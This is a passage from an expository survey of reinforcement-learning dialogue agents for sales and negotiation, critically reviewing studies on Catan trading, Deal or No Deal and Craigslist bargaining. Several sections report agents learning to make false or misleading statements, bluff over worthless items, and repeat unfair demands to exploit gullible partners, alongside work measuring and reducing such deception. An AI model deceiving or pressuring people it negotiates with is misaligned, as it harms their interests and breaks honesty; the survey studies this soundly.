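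Dividing each of the three scores by its standard deviation gives them equal influence. Equal weighting is still a judgment about what matters, and Hiraoka and colleagues chose it because they had no evidence that any one score mattered more.

Yang and colleagues rescaled their turn-level and terminal rewards separately for a similar reason. The reward for a sale is large and highly variable, so it can obscure the small turn-level rewards. With their full method, repetition between turns was 2.7%, compared with 15.3% for their strongest baseline on sales. They didn't report repetition without the separate rescaling, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from that step.

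### Thirteen people and a hidden operator

In the 2014 test with people, an operator hidden behind a partition listened to the customer and entered the matching dialogue act, and the policy returned its next moves. A search of the recorded sales conversations then found six suitable sentences. The operator chose one, edited it if it was hard to understand, and had a speech synthesiser read it out.

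Thirteen people each held four conversations, one with each policy, in random order. The fourth policy was a person, Hiraoka, who chose the moves. Hiraoka had spent about a year analysing camera sales but had no formal sales experience. After each conversation, the customers rated their satisfaction and named the camera they wanted to buy. These answers replaced the predicted scores in the reward.

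The learned policy with framing earned more reward than the random policy and the learned policy without framing, and almost as much as the human-chosen moves. The learned policy without framing had done well in simulation, but with people it did no better than random. The random policy also used framing, but at random times, so it seems that both framing and learning were needed.

In one conversation guided by the policy with framing, the operator first asked whether the customer wanted to photograph things near or far away. They then praised camera B's zoom, and the customer was interested in B. The operator agreed that B was popular, but then praised camera A for having almost the same parts as a single-lens camera at a lower price. The learned policy without framing also included questions about the customer's needs, but it could not follow them with praise. Instead, it used sentences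 that told customers to make up their minds, such as a request to decide after looking at the catalogue.

Praising B as well as A also correlated with success in the recorded sales. It may not have caused that success, since salespeople may have praised B mainly to customers who were already willing to talk. It is hard to separate these two explanations with a reward learned from 34 conversations.

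The simulation had overestimated satisfaction and, on the whole, underestimated persuasion success, especially for the policy with framing. But it had overestimated persuasion success for the learned policy without framing, which did much worse in tests with people. The simulation had therefore undervalued framing. Hiraoka and colleagues attribute the errors to the small number of recordings and the use of whole-conversation models on single turns. The second problem alone could lower the simulated persuasion score, because the simulated customer has had little chance to be convinced early in a conversation.

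With 13 people, a single sale changes a policy's success rate by almost 8 percentage points, so a policy reported as "almost equal" to a human may still differ from one in effectiveness. The operator's skill in picking sentences may also have improved every policy's results. The 2015 system had no operator. Customers typed their messages, a classifier labelled them, and a program retrieved the replies from a database of 2,022 sentences. In tests on recorded customer utterances, the classifier got about 69% of the labels right. Thirteen people tried this version, and the ranking was the same. The policy with framing again came close to the human-chosen moves. Its customers judged about 77% of its replies correct, compared with about 70% for the random policy.

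In both tests the customers played a role and spent no money. Chen argues that such participants are a poor guide to real decisions because their willingness to shop comes from the experiment, while a real customer may stop wanting to shop. Chen's simulated customers erred in the opposite direction from Hiraoka's. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), they scored an average of 0.40 too high when simulating people who never bought, but only 0.09 too high when simulating people who did.

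## Trading resources in Settlers of Catan

Hiraoka and colleagues had to estimate the reward for their camera salesman from 34 conversations. A board game already has a scoring system, so a designer can take the reward directly from the game. *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon, 2015) does this for Settlers of Catan, in which four players compete to settle an island.

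Players receive clay, ore, sheep, wheat and wood, depending on the dice and on where they have settled. They use these resources to build; a road, for example, takes one clay and one wood. A settlement is worth one point and a city two, and the first player to reach ten points wins. Players who lack a resource can trade for it. Both sides usually gain, but only one player can win, so a trade usually helps a rival too.

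*Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents* (Keizer, Guhe and colleagues, 2017) includes a typical exchange between human players. One player asks for an ore. Another refuses, and a third asks what the ore is for. The first player offers wheat, which the third has plenty of, and then wood. The third player would prefer clay or sheep, and the two agree on clay. To get this deal, the third player had to name the resources they needed in front of everyone at the table.

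### The trading policy

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues' policy handles only the trading. An existing program, JSettlers, runs the game and selects what to build. The policy chooses dialogue acts such as "sheep for clay".

The policy's state consists of 160 numbers. They give the player's stock of each resource, the type of land on each of the 19 hexagons, the settlements and roads at 134 positions, the location of the robber (a piece that players move around the board) and the number of turns so far. The state doesn't include what the other players have said, or even the offer that the policy is answering.

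There are 70 possible offers. A player can give one card (20 ways), two cards of the same type (20 ways) or two cards of different types (30 ways) in exchange for one card of another type. The other three actions are replies: accept, reject or make a counteroffer. Before each choice, the program removes the offers that the player doesn't have the cards to make, which speeds up learning. A player whose only card is a sheep has four offers left.

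The training method, deep Q-learning, resembles the camera system's. It stores up to 30,000 past moves with their results and repeatedly adjusts the network on a random 64 of them. The discount factor is 0.7, so a reward ten decisions later counts for less than 3% of its full value. A trained policy makes almost 150 offers in a game, so it mostly learns which trades bring rewards soon.

### Points as a reward

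The reward depends on whether the player has just gained points:

r = w × points gained, if the player gained any

r = 0.1 × total points, otherwise

The weight *w* is 1 for replies and 0.1 for offers. If a player with five points accepts a trade and gains a sixth, the reward is 1, compared with 0.5 for staying at five. If the move was an offer instead, gaining the point earns only 0.1, while staying at five still earns 0.5. As printed, the formula lowers the reward for an offer when the player scores, although the higher total slightly raises the reward on later moves. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues say only that they consider replies higher-level actions than offers, and they leave the comparison of reward functions to future work.

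Even a well-designed game score would measure only the policy's own success, not whether the other players got a fair deal or heard the truth.

### A supervised rival

The policy had no supervised stage, but Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used supervised learning to build a rival that served as a training opponent and a baseline. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 32 annotated games between people. It predicted which resource a person would give away in a given position, and was right 65.7% of the time. The rival learned only to make offers, and used the hand-written rules in JSettlers to reply to them.

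Three reinforcement-learning policies each trained for about 2,000 games, one against random traders, one against rule-based traders and one against supervised traders. Each pairing was tested over 10,000 games, with one player of one kind against three of another, so a player of equal strength would win 25%. Against three rule-based players, the supervised player won 27.4% of its games, and the policy trained against rule-based players won 53.4%.

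This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation. The two players made almost the same number of successful offers, 139 and 135 per game. But the reinforcement-learning policy took part in 343 trades per game and the supervised player in 270, so nearly all the extra trades came from accepting other players' offers. The supervised player never learned that part of the task, so a player that also imitated people's replies would have been a fairer baseline.

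The policy trained against random traders did nearly as well, winning 49.5% of its games against the rule-based players. Georgila and Traum's florists, by contrast, did very badly with a grocer unlike the one they had trained with. One likely reason is that a card's value in Catan depends largely on what the player can build with it, which a policy can learn with almost any partner. The rule-based players were also easy to trade with, and about 95% of the policy's offers to them succeeded.

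### Sixty-two games with people

Keizer and colleagues tested five kinds of bot with experienced players, who negotiated by typing in a chat window. Each person played one full game against three copies of the same bot. The reinforcement-learning bot had trained against the supervised bot. Four of the five bots used an improved strategy for building and other board play.

| Board strategy | Trading strategy | Games | Won by the person | Person's average points |
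|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rules with persuasion | 10 | 70.0% | 7.8 |
| Improved | Rules | 17 | 29.4% | 8.4 |
| Improved | Rules with persuasion | 15 | 26.7% | 7.5 |
| Improved | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 18.2% | 6.5 |
| Improved | Supervised | 9 | 44.4% | 8.7 |

People did worst against the reinforcement-learning bots, as the simulations had predicted. Keizer and colleagues conclude that these bots outperform human players but warn that the sample is too small for strong claims, and the warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. People won two of the 11 games. If they had been exactly as strong as the bots, they would still have won two or fewer about 46% of the time, and one more win would have put them above the 25% expected of equal players. The evidence that these bots are better than the supervised bots, against which people won four of nine games, is not much stronger.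 If the two kinds of bot were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of reinforcement learning would still appear about one time in five. If people's true win rate against the reinforcement-learning bots were 18%, it would take about 300 games to have a good chance of showing that it is below 25%.

The persuading bots could attach an argument to an offer, for example that the trade would give the other player the wheat needed to build a settlement immediately. People wrote both the arguments and the rules for using them, so the bots learned nothing about persuasion. Human players won four of 15 games against the persuading bot with the improved board strategy, and five of 17 against the same bot without arguments. These win rates are nearly the same, although the players scored about a point less when the bot argued.

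Board strategy seems to have mattered more. The persuading bot with the original strategy lost seven games out of ten. Winning at Catan is therefore a noisy measure of negotiating skill, especially in small samples.

### Learning to mislead

A player who can't offer cards it doesn't have can still mislead others about which cards it needs. *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2014) studied this in Taikun, a simple two-player game with three resources. The policy needs wheat and rock, and its opponent needs wheat and sheep. They trade cards one for one, and neither can see the other's cards. The policy earns 1,000 points for a win or a draw and loses 100 for a defeat.

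Against a rule-based opponent, the learned policy won 49.2% of its games. Efstathiou and Lemon then added three moves, "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" and "I really need sheep", and made the opponent gullible. After the policy uses "I really need rock", the opponent becomes less likely to give rock, to hinder its rival, and more likely to give wheat or sheep. The policy's win rate rose to 55.6%, although it received no reward for deception itself.

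In this run the policy often said falsely that it needed sheep. Researchers later found that word-level negotiators bluffed in a similar way, by feigning interest in worthless items. The policy also often said that it needed wheat, which was true but concealed its need for rock.

Efstathiou (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations*, reports that a policy from another run, trained with a different learning algorithm, hardly lied at all and won 59.2% of its games. In 20,000 test games, it said 87,123 times that it needed rock and only 18 times that it needed sheep. The statement about rock was true, and it worked because the opponent then gave away more wheat, which both players needed, and more sheep, which only the opponent needed. The reward favoured any statement that influenced the opponent in a way that helped the agent, whether or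 not the statement was true.

The opponent was gullible because Efstathiou and Lemon programmed it to be. Efstathiou defends its reaction as reasonable because an opponent that never gave away wheat won slightly more often than the rule-based one. That result supports withholding cards in this game, but it is weak evidence about whether people would believe the policy.

### Penalties for being caught

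Efstathiou also gave the gullible opponent a chance of detecting manipulation. The chance was 10% for the first "I really need" statement in a game and rose with each further one, reaching 100% at the tenth. After detecting manipulation, the opponent either stopped trading for the rest of the game or won immediately.

| Opponent's response to the statements | Policy's win rate | Statements per game |
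|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (policy trained without them) | 49.5% | 0 |
| Believes them | 59.2% | 7.8 |
| Believes them, but stops trading if it detects manipulation | 50.9% | 3.9 |
| Believes them, but wins immediately if it detects manipulation | 49.7% | 0 |

The policy stopped making the statements when detection meant immediate defeat. It still made almost four per game when detection only ended trading, even though the chance of detection within four statements is about 70% if the risk rises in equal steps. Starting the risk at 5% instead of 10% raised the win rate to 51.8%.

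*Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (2014), an earlier account of these experiments, reports that the policy wins an additional 4.5% of games despite the 10% risk. This 4.5% is the policy's lead over its opponent. The policy without the statements already led by 3.9 points, and the statements raised the policy's win rate by only about 1.4 points.

The penalty also attached the same risk to all three statements, whether true or false, so it gave the policy no incentive to prefer the true ones. With the milder penalty, the policy claimed to need sheep 26,807 times, compared with 18 times with no penalty. The penalty may not have caused this increase, because the two policies trained for different numbers of games and separate runs can settle on different statements. But to train an honest negotiator, a designer has to penalise false statements specifically.

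Efstathiou came closer to this with opponents that looked for contradictions, such as claiming to need wheat and then agreeing to give wheat away. The policy trained with the gullible opponent won less often against these opponents when detection meant immediate defeat. Efstathiou did not retrain the policy, so it is unclear whether it would have become more honest or just more consistent in its lies.

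### Influencing a rival with ordinary offers

Offers also reveal what a player needs, and Efstathiou built this into a two-player version of Catan's trading. The opponent becomes less willing to give a resource each time the policy asks for it. Each time the policy offers a resource, the opponent considers it less valuable and becomes more willing to give it. The policy has seven proposals to collect the two wheat and three rock needed to build a city.

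One policy had to be honest, asking only for resources it needed and offering only cards it held. Another could break both rules, and backed out if the opponent accepted an offer it couldn't honour. After three million training games, the honest policy succeeded in 35.8% of test games and the dishonest one in 36.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. A hand-written honest strategy succeeded in 25.3%. The honest policy had learned to offer cards it needed itself, because the opponent would then give them back more readily.

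Efstathiou and Lemon (2016), in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Negotiation Policies*, moved policies from the two-player version into the full four-player game. The dishonest policies won 35.8% of games against three bots that imitated human offers. Efstathiou and Lemon take this as evidence that manipulation affected those bots, and suggest that the people whose games supplied the training data may also have been susceptible. However, policies that had never learned to manipulate won 36.3% against the same bots.

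## Dividing books, hats and balls in Deal or No Deal

Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research laboratory designed a cleaner test of bargaining than Catan. In their task, the reward depends only on the deal, and both sides can do well. Their policy works at the word level.

### The task and the recordings

Two people see the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to divide them. Each person has a private value for each type of object, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each of them. Every type is worth something to at least one person and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10.

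The two players bargain in a chat window until one marks that they have agreed. Each player then separately enters the division, and if the entries conflict, both score 0. After ten turns they can also give up, in which case both score 0.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these dialogues from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The dialogues are short, averaging 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. About 80% ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents if they got the maximum score, so they had little reason to spend time improving a mediocre deal. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, warn that badly designed payments encourage workers to choose short, easy negotiations, and that models trained on the results learn to do the same.

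The task has remained popular. He et al. tested policies over dialogue acts on it. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang et al. (2026) trained a small language model on this task and five others.

### Imitating both speakers

The policy is a recurrent neural network, which reads and writes a conversation one word at a time. It receives six numbers, the count and the value of each type of object. Each recorded dialogue provides two training examples, one from each person's side. The network learns to predict every word in the conversation, whoever wrote it, and then the final division. Its supervised loss is

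L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier words, g) − α Σⱼ log p(oⱼ | whole dialogue, g)

where xₜ is a word, g stands for the six numbers, and oⱼ is one part of the division. The weight α is 0.5. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, with words in place of dialogue acts.

This produced fluent English, mostly by repeating the training data. When two copies talked to each other, 76% of their messages matched messages in that data. The way the network picks words may have made it even more willing to compromise. Lewis and colleagues doubled the logits before sampling each word, which squares the probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 1. This can favor accepting an offer, because there are few ways to accept and many ways to make a counter-offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply starts with "deal" with probability 0.4, or with one of six openings for a counter-offer, each with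 probability 0.1. After squaring and rescaling, the probability of "deal" is about 0.73, so the network would accept more often than the people it imitates.

### Practising against a frozen copy

In the second stage, one copy of the trained network, the learner, practised against a frozen copy in 4,086 simulated conversations. At the end of each conversation, every word that the learner had written received the reward

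R(xₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ)

Here r is the learner's score, μ is the running average of its scores so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the position of the word. The discount factor γ is 0.95. (Lewis and colleagues print a sum over all the learner's words in front of this expression. Kwon and colleagues give it without the sum, which makes more sense as the reward for a single move.)

Suppose the average score is 5.5 and the learner gets a deal worth 8. Its last word receives a reward of 2.5. A typical conversation has about 50 words, so the first word receives 2.5 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.19. If the partner refuses to make a deal, the learner scores 0 and its last word receives −5.5. The reward therefore penalises the learner for driving its partner away, but only if the partner sometimes leaves without a deal.

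When both copies learned, their language drifted from English, and Facebook described the agents in its account of the project as developing their own language for negotiating. The score depends only on the divisions the two agents enter, so it doesn't reward them for keeping to English if they can coordinate in some other way.

Freezing one copy forces the learner to write messages that get useful responses from a network trained on English. But the learner can still earn high rewards with meaningless strings of words that weren't in its partner's training data, as Yarats and Lewis (2017) point out in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. Lewis and colleagues therefore made one supervised update on 16 examples from the human data after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

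Interleaving supervised updates limited the drift but did not stop it. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on the human test dialogues after reinforcement learning. Some of the increase may reflect a change of strategy, because a tougher negotiator says things that people in the recordings rarely said. Supervised updates pull both the strategy and the language back toward the human recordings. Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained with interleaved updates can be too compromising when the recordings contain few disagreements.

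Yarats and Lewis avoided this conflict by separating the choice of message from its wording. Their network learns 50 codes for each collection of objects, and messages with similar effects on the rest of the conversation tend to share a code. Reinforcement learning then changes only how the network chooses a code, much as Xu and colleagues changed only the choice of dialogue act. Unlike dialogue acts, the codes don't need anyone to define or label them. With this method, 1% of dialogues contained a repeated message, compared with 12% when reinforcement learning with interleaved supervised updates changed the whole network.

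### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Lewis and colleagues also tried to get high scores without further training. Before each turn, the network writes ten candidate messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' words, and averages the scores. It then sends the candidate with the highest average. These simulated continuations are called rollouts.

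Reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters before a negotiation, and the network then chooses its messages without looking ahead. Rollouts leave the parameters unchanged but use extra computation on every message to simulate how the dialogue might continue. Both methods rely on a model of the partner learned from the same recorded dialogues, so both can overestimate how readily a real person will give in. They can also be combined by running rollouts with the network trained by reinforcement learning.

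### Did reinforcement learning beat imitation?

Lewis and colleagues tested four systems, first against the imitation model and then against Mechanical Turk workers, who thought they were bargaining with other people. Average scores count a failed deal as 0, except in the column for agreed deals.

| System | Score against imitation model | Agreement with imitation model | Score against people | Person's score | Score in agreed deals with people | Agreement with people |
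|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

"Deal or No Deal" says that its agents trained with reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans", but the overall scores don't support this. Reinforcement learning alone scored 4.3 with people, less than the 4.7 of plain imitation. Its deals were slightly better when it reached agreement, but it would have needed an agreement rate of about 73% to match imitation's overall score, and its actual rate was only 67.3%.

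Adding rollouts to reinforcement learning produced much better deals, worth 8.0 on average, but so many negotiations failed that the overall score was slightly below imitation's. The system that did best with people used rollouts without reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues don't report how many conversations these averages come from, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The best agent, which combined reinforcement learning and rollouts, averaged 4.6 against people, who averaged 4.2. Facebook said this agent matched human negotiators, but it came out ahead largely because its partners scored so low. People averaged 5.8 against the imitation model and 6.0 when bargaining with each other in the original recordings.

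Reinforcement learning did better in two later tests. Yarats and Lewis ran 1,415 dialogues in which people negotiated with one of six systems or another person. A word-level network similar to the original one scored 5.30 after imitation, 6.01 after reinforcement learning and 6.99 with rollouts. They don't report how often these negotiations failed, so it is unclear whether the agents drove fewer people away or just won better terms.

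In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) retrained the reinforcement-learning agent in much the same way and had 96 people bargain with it. About 20% of these negotiations ended without a deal, against 33% in the original test. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies counted failures. In around 30% of the conversations across the 2023 study, the person and the agent entered different final deals, mostly by mistake, and Chawla and colleagues corrected these by hand. Lewis and colleagues counted a mismatch as a failure, so their failures probably include both people refusing a deal and people or agents entering one wrongly. The retrained agent scored 5.58, but Chawla and colleagues did not test an imitation model with people, so their study can't show which method was better.

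These results show at most a modest advantage for reinforcement learning. The evidence for rollouts is stronger, since adding them to the imitation model improved its score in negotiations with people in both studies that tried it.

### Why a frozen imitator teaches stubbornness

During training, the learner never negotiated with a partner like the people who refused its deals. Its partner was a model trained on conversations, four in five of which ended in agreement, and it reproduced that tendency to agree regardless of whether the deal was good.

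Chawla and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a learner and a frozen partner divide two books, one hat and three balls. Each book is worth 1 point to the learner, and the hat and each ball are worth 2 points apiece. The books are worth nothing to the partner, the hat is worth 7 and each ball is worth 1. The learner asks for the balls, the hat and one book. The partner offers the balls and one book, keeping the hat. The learner replies that it will take the balls and the hat, and the partner accepts, which gives the learner 8 points and the partner 0.

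The learner could also have scored 8 points by taking three balls and two books, which would have left the partner with the hat and 7 points. Both deals earn the learner the same reward, so training reinforces the demand for the hat as much as it would the more considerate offer. A person would probably have walked away from that demand, but the learner gets no signal of this in training.

The frozen partner also can't learn to resist. If repeating a demand works, the learner does it more, and its messages become unlike anything in the partner's training data, which leaves the partner with no example of how to respond. Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained this way kept making the same unfair proposal. Lewis and colleagues saw their agents keep rephrasing the same demand, and sometimes open a message with "I agree" before making a different offer. People found this frustrating. In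 the training data, phrases like "I agree" usually came near the end of a conversation and were seldom followed by more bargaining, so the agents may have learned that using them made their own offers more likely to succeed.

Many people preferred 0 points to giving in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise. This leaves both sides worse off, and a person who cared only about points would never do it. A useful training partner therefore has to imitate people's anger at unfair treatment as well as their interest in the objects.

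### Changing the reward or the partner

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to reward the agent for a fair result, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the agent scores x and its partner scores y, the reward is

U = x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

The second term penalises the agent for scoring less than its partner, and the third for scoring more. With a and b both at 0, the agent is "selfish" and its reward is its own score. Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 for the "fair" agents. In the example with the hat, a fair agent earns only 2 from the deal that gives it 8 and its partner 0, but 7.25 from the deal that gives them 8 and 7, so it is strongly rewarded for leaving the hat.

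The other remedy was to change the practice partner, which could be the frozen imitator, an already trained selfish agent or an already trained fair one. If a conversation reached 20 messages, it ended without a deal and both sides scored 0. Two selfish agents often reach this limit because neither gives way, so an agent that practises against a selfish partner learns that conceding can score more than ending without a deal.

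Each of the six resulting agents bargained with between 90 and 103 people.

| Reward | Practice partner | Ended without a deal | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 |
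| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 |

Practising against a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failures. Practising against a fair partner did not help, probably because a fair partner also compromises quickly, so the learner is not penalised for being stubborn.

Chawla and colleagues single out the selfish agent with the selfish partner as the best of the six, and compare it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which self-interest benefits others. In one negotiation with a person over a book, three hats and a ball, the book was worth 10 points to the person. The agent first asked for the ball and the book, then settled for the ball and two hats, which gave the person all 10 points and the agent 7.

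The comparison with the invisible hand fits the people's scores better than the agent's. People scored about 1.5 points more with this agent than with the standard selfish one. The agent's score rose by only 0.3, and Chawla and colleagues found no significant differences between the six agents' scores. Two of the fair agents scored slightly more.

When a deal succeeded, fair agents averaged 6.28 points and selfish ones 6.79, but the fair agents made up for this by reaching agreement more often. People also liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with the outcome, which would matter more if the two sides were going to meet again.

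An agent trained against a fixed selfish partner meets only one kind of opponent. Chawla and colleagues tried training an agent against a variety of partners, but training became unstable. Kwon and colleagues instead updated a single partner as the learner changed. Their agents exchange dialogue acts, and the system looks for conversations in which the learner made moves to which the partner assigned low probability. An expert then takes over the partner's side, and the partner trains on the expert's replies. If the learner starts to badger the partner, the partner can learn to refuse. Kwon and colleagues report better deals for their agent with both simulated and human partners. Their expert was a second supervised model trained on better data, so they have not shown how well the method works with a human expert.

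### Asking for worthless books

Lewis and colleagues also found that their agents sometimes appeared to bluff. In one negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball, the agent, which used both reinforcement learning and rollouts, valued each hat at 5 points and everything else at 0. The person valued each book at 1 and each hat or ball at 2.

The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball wouldn't give them anything. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6. By first asking for books it did not want, the agent could later give them up as an apparent concession.

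Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine Pacific Standard, "No human programmed that behavior!" The magazine's article *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* describes the team as surprised and excited. Batra's statement is true, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to deceive, because an agent that starts every negotiation by asking for almost everything would produce the same conversation. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases without saying how often they occurred, or whether the agent asked for worthless objects more often when doing so helped it. The agent also never said in this conversation that it valued the books. The only false statement was the person's, about the ball, which was worth 2 points to them.

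Lies were easy to identify in Efstathiou and Lemon's trading game because the policy chose from three fixed statements. An agent that writes its own sentences can mislead by asking for something, leaving something out or changing the subject, and counting false statements would not detect any of these.

### Measuring what the listener believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, therefore measure deception by its effect on the listener. They describe the truth as a list of facts, φ, and have a language model estimate what the listener believes about each fact before and after the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

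M = (distance from φ to the final beliefs − distance from φ to the initial beliefs) / n

where n is the number of messages from the speaker, and the distance adds up the errors on all the facts. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

In one example, a seller describes a house that has three of the five features on a list. The buyer at first believes that it has all five, so the initial distance is 2. After three honest messages, the buyer is right about every feature and the distance falls to 0. The score is (0 − 2) / 3, or about −0.67.

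Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.672 for the number of messages a language model judged deceptive and 0.738 for how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction. Sixty dialogues are too few to establish that belief misalignment is a better measure than the amount of belief change.

In bargaining, the measure can miss a bluff about one object because true information about another cancels it out. In the negotiation over the four books, the agent's values serve as the facts. Suppose the person first guesses that the agent values a book at 0, a hat at 3 and the ball at 4, and by the end guesses 1, 3 and 0. The agent has misled the person about the books, but the total error has fallen from 6 to 3. With three messages from the agent, the score is −1, which counts as honest.

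Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models on Deal or No Deal, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. With no instruction about honesty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.48. When seven of the models were told to be honest about their preferences, all seven scored higher. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, went from 0.16 to 0.44, close to the 0.47 it scored when told to lie. The honesty instruction may have backfired, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest for their results in general, or the measure may work poorly on this task.

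### Training a model to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a reward in the house-showing task, in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house that doesn't fully match the buyer's wishes. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate dialogues between language models, then applied reinforcement learning over whole conversations. Their general method combines a reward for task success with a penalty for deception, but the least deceptive version was rewarded only for reducing belief misalignment.

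| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for task reward (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning for both (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning against deception (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step, reduced belief misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as a 77.6% reduction in deception without a significant loss in task performance.

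Both parts of that description are too generous. The task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter. The percentage also depends on what a score of 0 means after rescaling. Abdulhai and colleagues don't give the exact rescaling method, but say the original scores in this task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If they stretched that range evenly, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score 0.67. Even the standard model's 0.49 would then mean buyers had ended up closer to the truth. PPO clearly lowered the score, but it is hard to say what fraction of the deception it removed.

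Something in the training other than honesty may have caused the fall in task reward, since the KTO model trained only for task reward did no better at the task. Imitating filtered dialogues lowered belief misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward, so selecting the supervised data carefully looks like a reasonable first step.

A language model played the buyer in all these conversations and was not told to suspect deception. The same kind of belief estimate supplied both the reward and the final score, so the policy could have learned to produce messages that lead to good estimates without leaving a real buyer better informed. Abdulhai and colleagues also did not try the training on Deal or No Deal, where honesty could be a bigger disadvantage because a negotiator who admits that the books are worthless to it can no longer trade them for a hat.

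## Haggling over second-hand goods with policies over dialogue acts

To avoid the language drift in Deal or No Deal, He and colleagues trained policies over dialogue acts and compared them with word-level policies on the same tasks with the same rewards. After reinforcement learning, the act-level policies sounded much more human than the word-level ones, but did not earn more reward when negotiating with people.

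### The negotiations

He et al. took 1,402 advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist. They made three bargaining problems from each advertisement, with the buyer's private target at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. Either side could make a formal offer for the other to accept or reject, or quit without a deal.

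CraigslistBargain contains 6,682 conversations, which average 9.2 turns each and 15.5 words per turn, about twice as many words per turn as in Deal or No Deal. He and colleagues encouraged workers to embellish the goods and to bargain over extras such as delivery. One buyer asked for a couple of movies with a DVD player, and another pleaded that the item was for a very sick mother.

### One line through the system

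Take the line in which the television's buyer suggests 150 instead of the listed $275, and suppose the system is the seller.

The parser, a set of hand-written rules, turns the buyer's line into the dialogue act *propose(150)*. It treats a number as a price if it has a dollar sign, or if the words on either side often surround prices in the recordings. It then checks a list of patterns in a fixed order and stops at the first match. The first price in a conversation counts as *propose*, a new price after that as *counter*, and a repeated offer as *insist*. The rules are crude, so the plea about the sick mother would probably count as *disagree* because it contains "can't".

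The manager receives the acts so far but not the words. It works with prices on a scale where 1 is its own target and 0 is its bottom line. The recordings give sellers no minimum price, so He and colleagues set it at 70% of the listing price, here $192.50. On this scale, the buyer's proposal is

(150 − 192.50) / (275 − 192.50) = −0.52

A recurrent network reads the sequence of acts and produces the next one. If it chooses *counter(0.64)*, the seller asks for about $245.

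The generator then searches the recorded negotiations for counter-offers made just after a proposal. It ranks them by how closely the preceding line resembles what the buyer has just said. It samples one of the top candidates, favouring word sequences that are common in the recordings, and fills in the new price.

People wrote all these sentences, so training the manager can't make them ungrammatical, but they can still be out of place. In one test, a person said "Hi!" and the system, playing the buyer, answered that yes, it really needed one, and asked what colour it was.

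### Three rewards

Both kinds of policy started with supervised learning. The act-level manager learned to predict the next act in the parsed recordings, and the word-level network learned to predict the next word. Each then practised against a frozen supervised model, and He and colleagues kept the version that scored highest on a separate set of problems. They repeated this with three rewards:

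- **Utility** is the policy's own score, from 0 at the midpoint to 1 at its target price.
- **Fairness** is minus the gap between the two sides' utilities. The television deal at $225 scores about −0.41.
- **Length** is the number of messages in the conversation.

All three rewards are −1 if there is no deal, but the effect of this penalty differs. A utility policy scores the same without a deal as it would by accepting the other side's target price, so almost any deal is better than none. A fairness policy does better with no deal than with a price more than halfway from the midpoint to either target, which would score below −1. A length policy loses credit for the whole conversation if the other side leaves without a deal.

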